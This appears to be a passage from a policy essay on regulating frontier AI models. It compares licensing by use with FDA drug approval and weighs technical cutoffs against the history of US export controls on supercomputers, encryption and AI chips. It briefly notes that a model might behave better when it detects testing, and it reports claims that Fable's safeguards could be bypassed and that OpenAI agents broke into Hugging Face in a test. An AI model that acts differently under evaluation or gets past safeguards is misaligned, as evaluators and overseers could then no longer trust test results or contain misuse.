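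Open models also put pressure on prices. In AISI's simulated break-ins, one long attempt cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lower prices help small companies check their own networks, but they also help criminals, who could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's weaker model for the price of one with Claude.

The two sides partly agree about security work. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed companies shouldn't control those tools. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but they think its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do.

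The events of 2026 have strengthened an older argument that open models limit the power of whoever controls access to AI. Under the White House framework, officials help decide who gets the strongest models first. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which the government secretly names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leaves out the Democrats. A good open model limits the value of such favouritism, because everyone can get a model only a few months older.

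Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies by their spending and now works for OpenAI, takes nearly the opposite view. He argued that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism" (quoted in Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

Open weights may spread power less than either side of the debate assumes. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, demand overwhelmed its computers within three days, and the company stopped taking subscriptions. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model, but they needed large data centres.

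### Marginal risk

Both sides can agree that B is able to help a hacker and still disagree about whether releasing it matters. The usual way to settle this is to estimate the marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it doesn't

The second term isn't zero, because hackers already have search engines, other models and their own skills. If five open models are already better at hacking than B, releasing B adds almost nothing to what hackers can do. Similarly, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't require signatories to protect a model from theft if a more capable model already has public weights.

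*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) applies the same kind of comparison to Mythos. Lambert had argued that an accidental release of its weights in April would have accelerated existing risks rather than caused a step change, since GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible damage. A wave of serious flaws that commentators called "Black October" followed. By the end of October, Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming.

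A month of quiet is weak evidence anyway, because criminals may take a while to assemble all the steps of an attack. As Lambert points out, finding a flaw is only one of them. The Firefox exploit, for instance, also needs a website that lures victims.

This test should compare an open model with what attackers can actually use. Comparing it with the best closed model as if attackers could use both freely is an easy mistake. If the closed model's safeguards mostly hold, an equally capable open model adds a lot to what attackers can do.

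The other mistake is to reset the baseline for risk after each release. Suppose each new open release makes serious attacks 5% more likely than before. Every developer can truthfully call that a small change, but after 15 releases the risk has doubled (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08). A regulator could avoid this by comparing each release with the situation on a fixed date, but then a developer whose model adds no new risk would be held responsible for the risk added by earlier releases.

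### Four ways to treat an open release

| Option | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Test every new model before release | Tested with its refusals removed; could land either side of the line | Exempt, unless the fine-tuning improved its hacking |
| A higher line for open models | Exempt, as better open models exist | Exempt |
| Duties on hosting platforms | A site might have to label or remove it; existing copies remain | Unaffected, once the firm has its own copy of B |
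| No restriction | Only criminal law, after misuse | Hiring rules still apply |

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai voluntarily delayed releasing its model's weights for two weeks so that the model could be tested first. Z.ai let vetted security partners try the model and published its scores on two hacking tests, then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Nobody could have ordered Z.ai to stop, as a regulator could under a licensing regime.

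A legal version would have to be selective, because testers are scarce and people publish models constantly. A quick screen could exempt any model that clearly performs worse than existing open ones. The Center for American Progress would require public disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model, including an open one. These safeguards matter more for open models, because a refusal would block a publication as well as a product.

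Lawmakers might set a higher compute threshold for open models, say 10^26 FLOP, and leave closed ones at 10^25. That is reasonable if the duty is only paperwork and the aim is to spare universities and volunteers. It makes little sense if the duty is meant to prevent catastrophic misuse, because open developers, unlike closed ones, can't correct their mistakes after release.

A relative threshold is easier to defend. An open release would need permission only if it went well beyond the best open model already available. On Raschka's index, Ergo, at 323, would be exempt because Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro already scores 337, while a new open model scoring 360 would need permission. The drawback is that each Chinese release would raise the threshold for American developers, so companies like Moonshot would in effect help set US policy.

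A law could make websites that share models collect test results from uploaders, label risky models and take some down on request, but copies would still spread through foreign sites and private file transfers. The companies that run models for customers are better targets for regulation, because most people who want to use a model as large as GLM-5.3 will rent it. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights take up 320 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of a top gaming card.

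In 2025, the Trump administration considered an executive order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It also considered adding Chinese open-weight companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would cut off US access without a licence. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reported that it hadn't done so by October.

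Export law mostly exempts what anyone can already download, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Hosting looks like one of them for the largest models, but not for long, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer chips match the frontier within a year. B's hacking skill is about a year old, so people may soon be able to run something as good at home.

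**No restriction.** *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the security newsletter Risky Business, argues that open models have already made the debate about limiting closed ones irrelevant. On this view, governments should focus on helping organisations find and fix flaws faster. That is probably right for a model like B, because stopping its release would achieve little and the model can also help defenders.

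The argument is weaker for biology, since nobody can immunize people against a new pathogen in a few weeks. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and hacking tasks.

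## What does drug approval show about approving by use?

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and the approval covers only particular uses. Drug approval therefore combines a licence with a trigger based on use. Europe's high-risk rules for hiring software have a similar trigger, but they mostly let providers assess themselves.

### From the first trial to the pharmacy

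A drug company needs its first permission before any human takes the drug. It sends the FDA results from animal studies, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first trials. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, reviewers have 30 days to let the trials begin or impose a "clinical hold", which delays or stops them. Holds are rare, and reviewers more often suggest improvements to the trials.

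The company then tests the drug on people in three phases:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for benefits and more side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show a benefit and find rarer side effects | 25–30% |

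Multiplying these shares suggests that six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through all three phases. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of drug-development methods, puts the approval rate at about 10% and development time at 10 to 15 years.

After the trials, the company submits all its data. The FDA takes up to 60 days to check that the application is complete, and aims to decide within ten months, or six for priority drugs. Its inspectors also visit trial sites to look for invented or hidden data, as the FDA's *Step 4* explains. Reviewers judge whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the use the company proposes.

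The FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it during the trials, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.9999^3000, or about 26%. Once a million people take it, about 100 will suffer liver failure. The FDA can then require a new warning or remove the drug from the market.

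### The maker's intended use

Whether a product needs drug approval depends on what its maker intends it to do. A company needs approval to sell a plant extract as a migraine cure, but not to sell the same extract as a food flavouring.

Doctors are freer than drug makers to go beyond a drug's approved uses. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, doctors can generally prescribe it for another if they judge that it suits the patient, according to the FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*. The agency has not checked that the drug is safe and effective for the second disease. This "off-label" prescribing is common, and the Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* reports that more than half of cancer drug use is off-label.

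A maker can't necessarily avoid the trigger by keeping quiet about what its product is for. In a rule on intended use in the Federal Register (2021), the FDA rejected the argument that only marketing claims count as evidence of that use. The evidence can come from any relevant source, including the product's design and how the firm distributes it. But the law firm Sidley (2021) points out that a firm's knowledge of off-label use isn't enough on its own to show that the firm intends that use.

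A similar rule for AI would make it harder for developers to escape duties through their terms of service, which Colorado's law partly allows them to do. A developer that trained its model on thousands of exercises in writing exploits couldn't easily claim that hacking wasn't an intended use. The rule wouldn't cover a developer that merely knew hackers liked its model, and Model B's developer may well be in that position.

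Off-label prescribing also depends on doctors, who are trained and can lose their licence or be sued by patients. Most chatbot users have no such expert between them and the product. The closest AI equivalent is a restricted release like that of Anthropic's Mythos. A law could similarly reserve the strongest hacking tools for vetted security professionals, who could then use them as they saw fit.

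### Medical devices and planned changes

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, usually need clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves, generally need full approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

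Clearance is much cheaper than approval, but if each new device only has to resemble an earlier one, small differences can add up until the tenth has little in common with the first. Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy brought a metal hip implant to American patients through clearance, then recalled it in 2010 because too many implants were failing early.

Medical software creates a different problem because its makers want to update it often. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the medical device. The maker describes the changes it expects, how it will test each one and what risks they bring. It can then make those changes without asking the FDA again, but a significant change outside the plan needs a new submission.

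*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, notes that the FDA had allowed more than 800 devices with AI onto the market by May 2024. Generative AI is harder to approve by use because one device can answer many kinds of question. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's proposal to judge them by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. A tool that explains medical terms to patients would rank low on both scales, while one that orders treatment would rank high.

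PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether to require some of these devices to show competence in the clinical tasks they are meant for. This is closer to how governments license doctors, who pass exams on a sample of their work, than to how the FDA approves drugs. It may suit a general model better than a separate trial for every use.

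### What approval costs a small firm

*Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of developing 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. The median was $708 million and the mean $1.31 billion. Of the median, $150 million was direct spending on the drug itself. Most of the rest pays for drugs that failed, and a smaller part covers the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

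Those figures overstate the cost of regulation, because a careful company would run some trials even if no law required them. The FDA's own review is a small part of the total. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, observe that the main cost of an approval system is the experiments that come before the regulator's decision.

Trials also cost small companies more. Mulcahy and colleagues estimated that each additional month of one patient's participation cost the smallest fifth of firms $11,405, 81% more than the $6,289 it cost the largest fifth.

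The FDA gives small companies some help. A firm with fewer than 500 employees, including those of its affiliates, can ask the agency to waive the fee for its first application. The fee has recently been more than $4 million, which is a lot for a startup but well under 1% of the median development cost. In June 2026 the FDA also opened a website and a contact centre for companies without large regulatory teams. It clarified which manufacturing data they need before a first trial and says this can save 6 to 12 months (FDA, *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development*, 2026).

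Drugs for rare diseases get more relief. If a disease affects fewer than 200,000 Americans, the maker can get tax credits, seven years of protection from competitors and usually an exemption from the fee. Regulators may also accept smaller trials. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites an estimate that developing these drugs costs about 23% as much as developing other drugs. The relief depends on the number of patients, so large companies can claim it too. An AI law could similarly require less evidence for a tool that few people will use, provided that its failures would harm only those people.

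### Two kinds of mistake

An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide in the early 1960s because its maker hadn't shown that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, nearly all outside the United States. But the FDA also approved the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck sold for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a long trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

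Delaying approval also does harm. Several beta-blockers, which can prevent deaths after a heart attack, reached American doctors years later than European doctors. The harm from delay is harder to count, because nobody can identify the patients whom a drug would have saved. A regulator is therefore more likely to be blamed for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one.

Changing the amount of evidence trades one error for the other. For decades the FDA normally expected two successful large trials. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, a senior official, made one the default. They argued that better methods let the agency concentrate on designing a single good trial, BioPharma Dive reported. Former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal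 trials for most drugs*).

Suppose 100 drugs reach the final stage and 30 of them work. An effective drug has a 90% chance of passing each trial, and a useless one has a 2.5% chance. If the FDA requires one trial, it approves 27 effective drugs and about two useless ones. If it requires two, it approves 24 effective drugs and almost no useless ones (70 × 0.025² ≈ 0.04). The second trial keeps out about two useless drugs but also three effective ones, and it adds time and expense. Which rule is better depends on the disease and on how much harm a useless drug does. The real trade-off is milder, because a company with only one trial must by law also provide supporting evidence, such as results from related drugs.

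The FDA can also decide sooner by accepting a proxy. In some fields most new drugs are now approved on a "surrogate endpoint", such as a shrinking tumour, because waiting to see whether patients live longer would take years. Training compute is a similar proxy in AI law. The weakness of this approach is that companies are often slow to finish the follow-up research. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of 85 commitments to do further research on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of them.

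### Who wants an FDA for AI?

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, asked Congress in 2023 for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would weigh the risks and benefits of deploying AI on a large scale. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for a licensing agency at the same hearing. Carpenter and Ezell list Microsoft and the Future of Life Institute among those who have since proposed licences, variously for developing models, releasing them or running large data centres.

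Supporters hope approval will produce better evidence as well as fewer dangerous products. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites law professor Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The institute adds that rich technology firms can budget for fines, whereas a drug company that fails to satisfy the FDA cannot sell the drug. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. Frontier AI companies release new models every few months and would have the same incentive.

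The idea briefly reached the White House. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said in May 2026 that an executive order might ensure new models were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Tech Policy Press reported that the White House chief of staff played down Hassett's remarks, and that officials rewrote the draft order to forbid mandatory licensing. The investor David Sacks, who advises the president on technology, still worried that voluntary reviews might become compulsory. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued in July that the final order might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice.

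*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* opposes any such gate, arguing that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a medicine, because a model can speed up work across the whole economy, and that delays hurt startups and universities most. This is a strong objection to reviewing every model, but a weaker one to reviewing a few models from the largest companies, which can better withstand a delay.

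Most of these proposals would give a regulator the FDA's power to refuse approval. The FDA's requirement depends on a product's intended use, but these proposals would require a license based on a model's scale or abilities, regardless of its intended use. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, argues that if approval depended on use, a company could build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval only for one narrow, harmless application.

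### Where the analogy fails

Approval by use suits Model C quite well because the model has one purpose, screening job applicants. An employer could measure whether the people it recommends do better at work and whether it rejects some groups unfairly. But a bad hiring tool rarely does enough harm to justify years of trials. Model A might do enough harm to justify them, but it has no single purpose to test.

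The dangers of a general model are also harder to measure than those of a drug. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug reviewers know where to look for most harms, such as damage to the liver, and have enough patients to estimate how often each occurs. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Testers can try only the attacks they think of, and they may overlook serious ones. Before the 2008 crisis, regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions but didn't imagine a large enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model might also behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it.

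A drug's composition stays the same, so results from thousands of patients add up to one body of evidence. AI developers change their models often, and customers add tools or further training. After each change, the old evidence may no longer apply.

Enforcement is harder for AI models than for drugs because models can be copied. A drug that fails its trials poses little danger in storage, but a thief can copy an unreleased model and run it immediately. Insurers also help police medicine, because they generally pay only for recognised products from licensed providers, and nobody plays that role when someone runs Model B at home.

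Review time is another difficulty. The best open models are six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so a ten-month review of a closed model could end after attackers had downloaded an open model that hacks just as well.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for drug-style approval may not exist yet. They consider the biggest obstacles to be enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. But they think AI may eventually meet the conditions, partly because regulation itself created some of them for drugs. Federal drug law began in 1906 with inspections of products already on sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof that a drug works only in 1962. AI laws could likewise start with reporting duties and build up to approval. However, Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe during the learning period might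 be impossible to undo.

### Parts worth borrowing

Drug companies need permission before the first human trial, when nobody knows whether the drug is dangerous. The plan to run a risky test triggers the requirement. A similar rule for AI could require developers to submit a containment plan before testing the hacking skills of agents with their safeguards removed. That rule would have covered the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

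Later stages could also work for closed models, with company staff using a model first, then a few hundred vetted customers, then the public.

A drug stays off the market until its maker shows that it is safe enough. If AI law did the same, a model with an inconclusive test result, such as completing 17 of 40 hacking tasks, could not be released until its developer had better evidence. The developer should have to prove something specific, such as that the model can't break into well-defended systems, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe for every use.

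**Approval of planned changes.** Model A's developer could get one approval for a year of monthly updates, provided that it repeats the same hacking test on each update and the success rate never rises more than five percentage points above the approved version's. The comparison has to be with the approved version because, if each update were compared with the one before, the rate could rise four points a month, or 48 points in a year, without breaking the limit. ControlAI's proposal for automatic approval of "substantially similar" models needs the same protection.

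After release, developers could report serious incidents and finish studies that regulators had agreed to postpone. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study in which drug companies had fulfilled fewer than a third of their commitments, so the licence for a closed model should probably lapse if its developer doesn't deliver the studies on time.

All four need reviewers, and even the FDA is short of them. It had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 after losing many staff the year before, and the shortage was affecting drug companies (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). An AI agency would start with far fewer experts and would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

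## What do export controls show about technical cutoffs?

An export control makes it illegal to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government licence. The US Commerce Department keeps a list of civilian items that also have military uses. For computers, the list has usually included a performance figure above which an exporter needs a licence. Officials have been setting and revising these figures for more than thirty years, which makes export control the longest-running use of numerical thresholds to regulate computing.

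Export controls have never relied on a technical cutoff alone. Whether an exporter needs a licence also depends on the destination country, the buyer and sometimes the buyer's purpose.

### Supercomputers

Officials in the 1990s measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from the design of its processors. In February 1994, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) raised the speed at which a machine counted as a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500. The government was already negotiating to raise it to 2,000.

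From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier included China, Russia, India and Israel, and its limits changed most often:

| Date | Speed above which exporters needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| August 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones from January 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for both |
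| March 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Officials had little choice but to raise it because ordinary computers were improving so fast. According to the Arms Control Association, a desktop computer with Intel's Pentium III chip could perform about 1,300 MTOPS in 1999, nearly enough to count as a supercomputer under the 1994 definition. Intel expected to sell chips above 5,000 MTOPS the next year, so an office machine with two of them would probably have exceeded the 1996 limit for China.

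For the first few years, the rules also took context into account by setting a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. The government dropped this distinction in August 2000.

### What the auditors found

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed these controls several times. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called them ineffective because they limited each machine separately. Anyone could link many small, unrestricted computers into a cluster, and people had used ordinary parts to build clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. One of these clusters was at a research centre in India, a third-tier country. GAO also reported that government and industry experts considered MTOPS an outdated and invalid measure, because it measured new processor designs poorly and left out clustering.

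The controls may still have slowed some buyers. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer maker's software did automatically.

A training-compute threshold avoids the clustering problem because it counts all the compute used in a training run, however many chips the developer uses. It can still miss a series of small modifications to a model.

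GAO's February 2000 report *Export Controls* also found that the executive branch had yet to explain which security interests it was protecting at each level of performance. The president's later reports to Congress discussed only selected military uses, although the law required the reports to cover all of them.

In January 2002 the president raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the justification focused on how widely available such computers were. The government had expected many companies to sell machines with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, but IT World Canada reported that only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had such a machine, and that GAO called the decision "analytically weak".

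The auditors criticised the old limits on computer exports for failing to stop anyone and the new ones for being raised without good evidence. Both problems are easier to fix if someone has worked out what an army can do with a computer of a given speed. AI law has a similar gap, because lawmakers chose the 10^26 FLOP threshold largely by comparison with existing models, not from evidence that models become dangerous at that point.

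The government replaced MTOPS in 2006, more than five years after GAO's experts called it invalid. The change had to go through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, was

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

where R is each processor's peak speed in trillions of high-precision operations per second, and W is a weight. The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and suited much scientific work, and 0.3 for all others. The limit was 0.75. A machine with ordinary processors could therefore reach 2.5 trillion operations per second without a licence, but one with vector processors could reach only about 0.83 trillion.

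The weights adjusted a raw count of operations for how useful those operations were, much as "effective compute" would adjust a FLOP total. This was practical for hardware because inspectors could see which type of processor a machine had. Effective compute is harder to calculate because developers keep their training methods secret.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally approved mass-market software for export only if its keys had 40 bits or fewer. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad.

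The US government limited the strength of exported encryption so that its spies could break it. But ordinary criminals gained the ability to break it too, and the limit came to help them more than it helped the spies. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student, used about 250 computers to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The same machines would have needed about 26 years to break a 56-bit key, which has 65,536 times as many possibilities. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke one in 56 hours with a machine that cost under $250,000.

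Officials loosened the encryption export controls in steps. From the end of 1996 they let companies export 56-bit products if the companies promised to build in a way for the government to recover keys. Two years later they dropped that condition. In January 2000 they stopped using key length as the main test and let companies sell products with keys of any length to most foreign customers after a single technical review.

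Published source code was harder to control. In 1994 the State Department let people export a book containing encryption programs but refused permission for a floppy disk with the same code. A federal appeals panel decided in 1999 that source code was protected speech, but the court later withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case. Under the 2000 rules, anyone could publish encryption source code online if they emailed the government its location. In 2021 officials dropped the email requirement for code that uses standard encryption methods.

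Open model weights raise a similar question, since they are also files that people publish and copy. However, the government relaxed its export controls on encryption partly because strong encryption defends its users and most of the code was already available abroad. Neither reason would apply to weights that were far better at attacking systems than anything already public.

The limits also weakened security long after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

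### Chips made to fit the limit

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the sale of AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both of two limits. The first was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, where TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. BIS included the second limit because large training runs need thousands of chips that constantly share results.

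Nvidia responded by selling chips with slower connections. The H100, its best chip, performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,824. The H800, which Nvidia made for China, had essentially the same TPP, more than three times the limit, but it needed no licence because its connections ran at only 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s after its engineers found ways to work around the slow connections.

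In October 2023, BIS removed the connection limit and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. To stop companies from combining many smaller chips, it also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. For example, a 400-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 2,390 has a density of about 5.98, so it would have needed a licence even though its TPP is about half the 4,800 limit. Lower limits covered somewhat weaker data-centre chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

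Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under both. But the H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing performance, whereas the H800 had given up almost none. The 2023 limits were harder to get around cheaply because they measured what buyers most wanted. (Buyers also wanted fast memory, which helps in running a trained model, and the rule didn't limit that. The H20's was faster than the H100's.)

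A training-compute threshold works better if it resembles the 2023 export rule more than the 2022 one, so that developers have to give up capability to stay under it. Each year it becomes more like the 2022 rule, because better methods and distillation let developers build more capable models with the same training compute.

BIS has since started to regulate whole data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips they know will go to a data centre giving Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 760 H100s. At 50% utilisation, that many chips would need about ten months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and more than eight years to perform 10^26. The rule adds up computing power across linked data centres,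 which deals with the clustering problem GAO described in 2000.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last week of the Biden administration, in January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion extended export controls to AI models themselves. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes the rule, which created a new category for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more and required a licence to export them to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called training compute "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model".

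The rule combined the compute threshold with the destination and the exporter:

- Companies based in the United States and 18 close partners, such as Japan and Germany, could store the weights in most countries without a licence if the data centre met strict security standards.
- BIS would normally refuse a licence for China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo.
- For most other countries it would also normally refuse, unless one of the trusted companies kept control of the weights.

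BIS also claimed power over closed models that foreigners trained abroad on chips subject to its controls. Because nearly all advanced chips depend on some American technology, this covered almost every large model in the world. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce the claim.

The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if the closed model's training compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Publishing a better open model would therefore automatically exempt every closed model less powerful than it. Of the four example models, Model A, a closed model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, would have needed a licence unless an open model was more powerful. Model B would have been exempt both because its weights were public and because its training compute was too low.

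Companies were to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and would replace it. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, seven Republican senators had urged its withdrawal, arguing that it would push countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes.

The legal repeal took another 18 months. In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still in effect because Commerce had taken none of the formal steps to rescind it. Commerce rescinded it in November 2026 as part of a rule on remote access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

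The episode suggests that a threshold set by regulation can quickly lose its effect after an election, whereas removing one set by statute, like California's, takes a legislative vote. It gives no evidence about whether a 10^26 FLOP threshold for weights would have worked.

### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was the public version, with safeguards against hacking. The letter covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. HSF Kramer, a law firm, reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

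The letter contained no compute figure or test score. A US company, apparently Amazon according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, had told officials that researchers could get past Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, already public flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

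Commerce eased the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Commerce's letter, which mentioned, without details, Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored global access, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

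Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

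"Is informed" letters like this one are private, and BIS has often used them to stop chip sales to particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the method as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented. The regulation Lutnick cited applies to specific countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country.

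Lawyers have also questioned whether using a model counts as an export. A customer in Canada who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not the weights. Between 2009 and 2014, BIS concluded in three opinions that letting foreigners use software over the internet isn't an export if they don't receive the underlying technology or source code. Congress has been considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think BIS lacks that power.

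Commerce could reply that a customer who asks enough questions can extract much of a model's skill through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program with a lot of effort, but giving the program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export. The distillation argument is stronger as policy than as law. Chinese companies have shown that distillation works at scale, but extending the definition of an export would normally be up to Congress.

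Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order on 23 June. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process for emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the order had no interagency review and didn't need one.

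The November rule on data centres avoids part of this dispute because it licenses physical chips and considers remote use when assessing where they are going.

### When the same thing is available abroad

Technical cutoffs in export controls most often fail because of what officials call "foreign availability." Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, an item has foreign availability if the countries a control targets can get it elsewhere without restriction, in enough quantity and at comparable quality to make the control ineffective. GAO reported the Commerce Department's view that the key to an effective control is to set the limit above the level of foreign availability.

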